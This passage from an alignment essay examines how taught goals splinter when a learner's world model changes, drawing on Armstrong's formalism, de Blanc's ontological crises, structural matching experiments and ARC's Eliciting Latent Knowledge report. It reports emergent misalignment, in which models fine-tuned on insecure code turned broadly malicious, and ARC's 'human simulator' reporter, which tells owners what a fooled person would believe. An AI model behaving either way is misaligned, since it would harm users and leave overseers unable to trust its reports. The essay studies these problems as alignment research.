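A larger model does not necessarily remove the problem. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) compared three versions of the language model Tülu 3 that had learned from the same fine-tuning examples. The largest had about 50 times as many parameters as the smallest. All three had picked up accidental patterns in the examples, such as replying briefly in Malay and Indonesian. The smallest model showed these patterns most consistently, but size made no large difference.

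Changing the course of training didn't help much either. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried several training schedules on one narrow set of examples and found no strong case of a model that learned the lesson equally well but behaved better elsewhere. They also found that a model's activations before fine-tuning could predict how it would answer particular questions afterwards, which is again a correlation. The model's existing ordering seems to have favoured one reading of the examples quite firmly here, whereas the copies of ResNet-50 ended up with different readings by chance.

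Different examples did help. Betley and colleagues repeated their programming experiment with the same number of examples and the same insecure code, but now the user explicitly asked for insecure code, for example for teaching purposes. The examples no longer fit the rule "harm the person who asks", and the model no longer became broadly malicious. Another 6,000 tasks of the original kind would still have fit both rules. To write requests that ruled one out, the researchers had to suspect that the model was responding to the apparent intention behind the code, and they had reason to suspect this only after seeing it misbehave.

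## What happens to a taught goal when the world model changes

A learner that discovers new features after a lesson has to apply the old goal in a new world model. A goal taught by example consists of the labelled cases and the similarity ordering that extends them to other cases. The labelled cases are fairly easy to transfer, because the learner can look at the same objects again and describe them in its new terms. The ordering is harder to transfer, because it includes no weight for a feature the old model left out.

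### A fourth feature

In the eight-object example, labels for A, B, E and F removed every disagreement between teacher and learner. Suppose the learner now notices that some blocks are matte and others glossy. Finish is useful to know because glossy blocks slide more easily, so the learner gives it a weight of 3 and keeps its old weights for shape (1), colour (3) and size (1). The teacher gives finish a weight of 0. The two "yes" blocks turn out to be matte and the two "no" blocks glossy. The learner then sees a new block that is round, red and large, like A, but glossy. The table gives its distance from each labelled block.

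| Labelled block | Shape, colour, size, finish | Label | Teacher's distance | Learner's distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | round, red, large, matte | yes | 0 | 3 |
| E | round, blue, small, matte | yes | 2 | 7 |
| B | square, blue, small, glossy | no | 5 | 5 |
| F | square, red, large, glossy | no | 3 | 1 |

The teacher finds the new block nearest to A and says "yes", but the learner finds it nearest to F and says "no". Before the learner noticed finish, it would have taken the block for another A and accepted it. Now that it distinguishes finish, the eight kinds of block have become sixteen, and it disagrees with the teacher about eight of the twelve unlabelled kinds. It accepts every matte block and rejects every glossy one.

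The learner still reproduces all four labels after the change. But the labels left 2^4 = 16 possible extensions in the old model, and they leave 2^12 = 4,096 in the new one. Finish always goes with shape among the labelled blocks, so whichever feature has more weight determines how the learner classifies new cases. The learner gives shape a weight of 1, so any weight above 1 for finish would have had the same effect. No quiz during the lesson could have revealed this, because the learner could not yet represent the rule "matte".

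The learner could instead keep its old verdicts on all eight kinds and judge each new block as it would have before it noticed finish. This amounts to fixing the weight of finish at 0. It gives the right answer here, but only because this teacher doesn't care about finish.

### Armstrong's picture of model splintering

*Technical model refinement formalism* gives Armstrong's idea of model splintering a mathematical form. A model is a triple M = (F, E, Q). F is a set of features, such as pressure and temperature. E is the set of environments the model covers, where an environment is a combination of feature values. Q is a probability distribution over E, which contains the model's predictions, such as the likely temperature of a gas whose pressure, volume and amount are known.

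A second model, M* = (F*, E*, Q*), refines the first if it meets two conditions. First, there is a map q from some part of E*, called E*₀, onto all of E, so that every old environment corresponds to at least one new one. Second, the new model's predictions, translated back through q, are at least as good as the old ones, judged by some mixture of accuracy and simplicity.

Now let R be a reward function that scores the old environments. A refactoring of R is a reward function R* for the new model that gives the same scores wherever q applies:

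R*(e*) = R(q(e*)) for every e* in E*₀

Outside E*₀, a refactoring can give any scores. The formalism therefore uses natural refactorings, which extend R in some simple way. The goal has a clear translation if there is exactly one natural refactoring, but the change of model splinters the goal if there are several or none.

Armstrong's standard example is a gas. The ideal gas law treats all gases alike, so it gives a pressure of 24.9 bar for one mole of any gas in a one-litre tank at 300 kelvin. The more accurate van der Waals equation accounts for the size of the molecules and their attraction to each other, which vary from gas to gas. It gives 22.4 bar for carbon dioxide and 25.5 bar for helium, so one environment in the old model becomes several in the new one.

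Suppose someone had taught a machine to look after such a tank by showing it examples in which the tank was always at 300 kelvin and 24.9 bar. Under the ideal gas law, keeping the tank at 300 kelvin also keeps it at 24.9 bar, and vice versa. With carbon dioxide, however, 24.9 bar requires about 329 kelvin, so the machine can't do both. Both goals are simple and fit every old example, so the taught goal has splintered into two. A goal about only the tank's volume would not have changed.

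Whether the blocks goal splinters depends on the choice of q. If q ignores finish, every new kind of block corresponds to an old one, and the only possible refactoring is to accept round blocks. If q covers only the combinations in the lesson (matte round blocks and glossy square ones), "round" and "matte" are equally simple refactorings. The definitions allow either choice of q. The second seems safer, because the learner can then see that it has a decision to make. But that decision can't be settled within the formalism, since "natural" is as hard to define here as "similar" was for Quine.

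There is also a question about which changes of model the formalism covers. In his slides *“Generalised” models*, Armstrong replaces q with a relation r that pairs each old environment with the new ones compatible with it. For every set E₀ of old environments and every set E₁ of new ones, he requires that

Q₀(E₀) ≤ Q₁(r(E₀)) and Q₁(E₁) ≤ Q₀(r⁻¹(E₁))

Suppose the old model gives a leak a 50 per cent probability, and the new one distinguishes leaks of different gases. The probabilities of these leaks must then add up to at least 50 per cent, so a learner that discovers leaks happen only 40 per cent of the time breaks the rule. The strict conditions therefore let a learner add or drop detail but not correct a mistaken probability. Armstrong describes most changes of model as a refinement followed by an improvement to Q, and says his formalism doesn't yet integrate such improvements.

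*Generalised models* starts to relax the conditions to allow imperfect correspondences. *Examining Armstrong's category of generalized models* objects that none of the proposed conditions captures the right class of changes. Part of the problem is that r specifies only whether two environments are compatible, while the models use probabilities. The suggested fix is to replace r with a joint probability distribution over the features of both models. The formalism can describe a splintered goal, but until someone settles which maps between models should count, it provides few theorems about when a goal will survive.

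### Energy, temperature and mass

Some concepts survive a change of model better than others. In the AXRP interview, Armstrong contrasts energy with temperature. Energy before relativity and energy after it are not quite the same thing, but he sees a definite continuity between them and no serious rival for the role. The formula makes this plausible. In relativity, a body of mass m moving at speed v has the energy

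mc² / √(1 − v²/c²) = mc² + ½mv² + ⅜mv⁴/c² + …

The first term doesn't depend on speed, and the second is the kinetic energy of the older physics. At 30 metres per second, the remaining terms increase that kinetic energy by less than one part in 10^14. A machine that had learned to spend as little energy as possible on moving things would rank everyday movements as before, and it would use the same formula to decide what to do about very fast ones.

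The everyday concept of temperature has at least two possible successors in a more detailed world model: the physical quantity, which Armstrong gives as the derivative of energy with respect to entropy, and how hot or cold things feel. In a room at 18 degrees, a metal chair and a wooden one have the same temperature, but the metal one feels colder because it draws heat from the skin faster. Someone who learned "cold" by touch and later got a thermometer would have to decide which successor an old request referred to. A guest who asks for a chair that isn't cold means the feeling, while a pharmacist who asks for a cold place to store vaccines means the thermometer reading.

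Armstrong warns that physics may give too favourable an impression, since its concepts may seem to have only one successor because physicists discarded the others. *Technical model refinement formalism* lists inertial mass as a feature that splinters. In Newton's physics, a body's mass is the sum of the masses of its parts, and it also measures how hard the body is to accelerate. In relativity, these two quantities can differ. A hot brick is very slightly harder to accelerate than when it is cold, although it consists of the same atoms.

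### Matching two models by their structure

If the new model contained a recognizable copy of the old one, a learner could translate its goals without further examples. De Blanc explored this possibility in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011). In this literature, an ontology is the set of states and objects an agent uses to model the world. An agent faces an ontological crisis when it replaces its ontology and its goal is no longer well defined. In de Blanc's example, an agent must keep a region at a certain temperature, which it understands as the movement of atoms. It then adopts quantum mechanics, in which atoms are not basic and may not appear at all.

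His method uses a map φ that gives, for each state in the new model, a probability distribution over the states of the old one. The value of a new state is the average value of the old states that φ assigns to it. To find φ, a program also looks for a map in the other direction, and adjusts the two until each model can simulate the other. If an agent translates a state into the other model, predicts the result of an action there and translates back, it should get roughly the same prediction as it would using only the first model. The two models should also predict similar sensor readings.

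De Blanc tested this on an agent that wants to stand at the right-hand end of a corridor. The agent believes the corridor has four positions, then learns it has five. In the best of ten runs, the program matched the new ends with the old ends and divided the new middle position about equally between the two old middle ones. The translated goal was still to stand at the right-hand end.

The translation would work less well for a graded goal. If the four old positions were worth 0, 1, 2 and 3 points, the five new ones would be worth about 0, 1, 1.5, 2 and 3. The first and last steps would each be worth twice as much as either middle step, though nothing about the corridor justifies the difference. De Blanc calls his method ad hoc and says it would require too much computation for large models. He also leaves open what to do when an agent gets new sensors, which may be how the learner in the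 block example came to notice finish.

The corridor is an easy case because the agent's sensors distinguish the two ends and its commands for moving left and right keep their meaning. With neither clue, a translation that swapped the ends would have fit just as well and could have sent the agent to the wrong one.

More generally, suppose two models contain the same number of objects and some matching between them preserves every triplet. Any other matching that does so differs from the first by a symmetry, meaning a rearrangement of the objects that leaves their similarity ordering unchanged, so there are exactly as many such matchings as symmetries. For example, the four corners of one square can be matched with those of another in 24 ways, of which 8 preserve every triplet (four rotations and four reflections). If a teacher identifies one corner, two of these matchings remain, because a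 reflection across the diagonal through that corner leaves it in place. Also identifying an adjacent corner leaves only one. Identifying the opposite corner instead would still leave two, because it lies on the same diagonal.

A structure with no symmetries can be matched without any identified objects. But the rule assumes that the two models share an ordering, and a perfect fit doesn't prove that they do. In the original eight-object example, the teacher's and the learner's orderings have the same structure, with shape and colour exchanged. Sixteen matchings preserve every triplet, but none pairs every block with itself. One pairs A, B, C and H with themselves but pairs the round blue blocks with the square red ones. Someone who looked only at the fit would wrongly conclude that the teacher and learner understood each other perfectly.

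Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues (2023), in *Gromov-Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences between the color similarity structures*, tried matching by structure on real judgements. They had ratings of how different 93 colours looked from each other, from 426 people with typical colour vision and 257 with red-green colour blindness. They also asked two language models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, to rate the same colours, which they described by numerical codes. A program then matched the colours without knowing which was which, using only the ratings. If D and D′ are the two tables of differences, the program looks for the matching Γ that minimizes

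Σ (D_ij − D′_kl)² Γ_ik Γ_jl

where Γ_ik is the degree to which it matches colour i in the first table with colour k in the second. The following table compares typical viewers with each of the others. Random matching would get about 1 per cent right.

| Compared with typical viewers | Rank correlation of the ratings | Colours matched correctly |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.77 | 91.4% |
| LAB, a standard colour space | 0.71 | 4.3% |
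| GPT-3.5 | 0.62 | 11.8% |
| RGB, another standard colour space | 0.60 | 5.4% |
| Red-green colour-blind viewers | 0.57 | 7.5% |

GPT-4's correlation with people was only slightly higher than LAB's, but it matched 85 of the 93 colours correctly and LAB matched only 4, possibly because colours are nearly symmetrical. Hues form a circle, so if two sets of ratings differ a little, a match that rotates the circle may fit better than the correct one. The result shows that structure can be enough to match two orderings when they are very similar. It doesn't show that two independent learners would have such similar orderings, because GPT-4 presumably learned from a great deal of human writing about colour.

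Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, did something similar with programs that represent texts as lists of numbers, or embeddings. They trained a translator between two such programs on a million passages from each, with no passage in common. The translator had to produce lists that another network couldn't distinguish from real ones, recover the original list when translating there and back, and preserve the similarities between passages. On new passages from the same source, the candidate closest to the translation, out of 8,192, was the right one in 82 to 100 per cent of cases, depending on the pair of programs.

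On medical records, the results were much worse for many pairs. Several had success rates of 8 to 14 per cent, and one had 1 per cent. Training was also unstable, so Jha and colleagues ran it several times and kept the best result. A learner in an ontological crisis would have to identify the best translation without an answer key, as the colour-matching program did by choosing the one with the smallest mismatch. The medical results also suggest that a translation can work very well on familiar material and fail on the new cases the learner needs it for.

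### Teaching the translation by example

If structure doesn't settle the translation, a teacher could give examples that pair descriptions in the old terms with descriptions of the same cases in the new ones. But a translator that learns from examples has the same problem as any other learner, which is that more than one translation can fit them. A translator that ignores finish and one that takes "matte" to mean "round" both get all four labelled blocks right.

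In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) worked out a version of this argument for machine learning. ARC describes the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's. In the report's main example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault. One part of the system, the predictor, predicts what a camera will show after a given series of actions. But a thief might have tampered with the camera, and the owners want to know whether the diamond is really there. They therefore train a second part, the reporter, to answer questions using the predictor's internal state.

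The report supposes that the predictor and the owners both reason with networks of variables linked by probabilities, but use different variables. The predictor might record what is at each point in space, while the owners think in terms of "in the vault" or "in a robber's bag". A reporter could then work in two ways. The direct translator converts the predictor's variables into the owners'. For example, it can find the diamond's coordinates and check whether they lie inside the vault. The human simulator uses only the actions and the video to work out what a person who saw them would believe.

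The owners can train the reporter only on cases where they are sure of the answer, and the direct translator and the human simulator agree in all of these. The two reporters differ when a thief fools the camera in a way that no person could detect. The direct translator then reports that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator reports that it is still there. More examples from the owners won't separate the two, because the owners can't correctly label a case that deceives them. A wrong label would favour the human simulator, which would make the same mistake.

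Like energy, the diamond's location has one clear counterpart in the new model. The owners know what they mean by "in the vault", and the predictor has the information needed to tell whether the diamond is there. But even when a concept has only one reasonable translation, examples may not lead the learner to it.

Favoring some kinds of reporter doesn't easily solve the problem either. ARC's *ELK prize results* considers rewarding reporters whose answers depend more on the predictor's internal state, which the human simulator ignores. But a reporter could use that state only to choose at random among situations that fit the video. Its answers would then vary with the state without reporting what the predictor had inferred. According to *Prizes for ELK proposals*, the problem seems particularly hard when the two models differ severely, which is also when matching by structure is least likely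 to work.

Christiano and colleagues look for training methods that work in the worst case, so they reject a method if they can describe a single plausible situation in which it fails, however unlikely. They say it isn't obvious which reporter ordinary training would produce. Their argument therefore shows that the examples alone don't determine the reporter, not that training would produce the wrong one. The regress may also be a smaller problem than it looks, because a reliable translator would work for every goal that people had stated in the old terms and so would justify far more effort than any single lesson. But more examples of the same kind would leave the translator underspecified, so that effort would have to go into something else.

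### When the old ordering should change

Quine's account of science is a reason to hesitate before protecting a learner's old ordering from new discoveries, as the block example may suggest doing. He thought science moves towards a theoretical standard by which things are similar to the degree that they are "interchangeable parts of the cosmic machine", in a passage that Evolving Thoughts reprints. He also thought that changes in a person's system of kinds may make predictions more dependable.

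A learner that refuses to make such changes can fail its teacher. Suppose a parent teaches a child to gather edible mushrooms by showing a basket of examples, and the child judges new mushrooms by their colour and cap shape. The child later studies chemistry and learns that one lookalike contains a deadly poison. Under the old similarity ordering, the lookalike still belongs in the basket. The parent wanted something safe to eat, so they would want the child to use the new ordering, which takes the poison into account.

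The same could be true of finish. Suppose the box is a toddler's toy box and the glossy paint contains lead. The teacher gave finish a weight of 0 because she hadn't noticed it or didn't know about the lead, and once she knew, she would want the glossy blocks left out. If she had given it a weight of 0 because she didn't care about it, the learner should keep ignoring it. The four labels are the same in both cases, and so are any answers she gave about similarity before she learned about the lead. The learner has to find out whether the teacher ignored a feature out of indifference or ignorance.

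Quine's later, scientific standard of similarity can't always settle how a learner should interpret a taught goal after its world model changes, because that standard serves prediction and theory, and people have other purposes. Two blue tiles may get their colour from different metals. A chemist has good reason to put them in different kinds, but someone who wants the tiles to match across a kitchen wall does not. A learner choosing tiles for that wall should know about the metals and still judge similarity by colour, as it did before.

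Improvement is harder to judge for moral goals. Armstrong's favourite example of a successful extension is the one from "all men are created equal" to votes for women. He acknowledges that this seems to contradict what its writers intended. A learner that had frozen their ordering in 1776 would have rejected the extension. I agree that this would have been a mistake, but people who call the extension a success are judging it by the standard it produced. A learner in the middle of such a change can't use that standard to choose its next step.

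### What to carry across

How a learner should prepare for a change in its world model depends on which of the four views about shared similarity is right. If people share an innate standard, the learner should carry over the similarity ordering itself. A human learner can also extend that ordering to new features. For example, a person who notices for the first time that some blocks are glossy can guess how much gloss would matter to another person. A machine that had only copied people's answers about the old features would have no answer to copy for gloss. The human's guess is less trustworthy for features that no human ancestor could perceive, such as the attraction between gas molecules.

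In the block example, the learner's new model still contains "round", and the learner can pick it out, but nothing in the model marks it as the feature the lesson was about. The world itself gave the learner its reason to attend to the blocks' finish. This is a problem for the view that the world supplies the standard of similarity, so that the learner needs to carry over nothing extra because a better model will still contain the groupings that matter. That view works for energy, and it guarantees that a good predictor will have some representation of where the diamond is. The best case for it is natural latents, which agents can translate into each other's terms.

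An adaptive teacher would want the learner to stay in contact, so that teaching can resume after each change. Correcting the learner with labels alone would take four more labels, since each one corrects only the labeled block and the block that differs from it in size. One question about similarity would correct the same errors. If the learner asks whether the glossy A is more like the matte A or the glossy F, the teacher will choose the matte A, and a learner that adjusts its weights to fit this answer will get all sixteen kinds right. But the teacher has to be able to see the new feature, just as the owners of the diamond can't answer questions about tampering that they can't detect.

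Under the fourth view, the learner carries over its list of rival readings, but the old list isn't enough. After seeing the labels for A, B, E and F, the learner would have rejected "red" and "large" and kept only "round". It couldn't have listed "matte" before it knew about finish. The learner therefore has to go back to the labelled cases after the change and draw up a new list. Among single features, "round" and "matte" both fit, and one label for the glossy A would decide between them. Until the teacher provides that label, the learner can accept matte round blocks, reject glossy square ones and set the other eight kinds aside.

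To do this, the learner must have kept the labelled blocks themselves, or photographs that show their finish. If it kept only a note that a round, red, large block was a "yes", it can't tell whether the block was matte.
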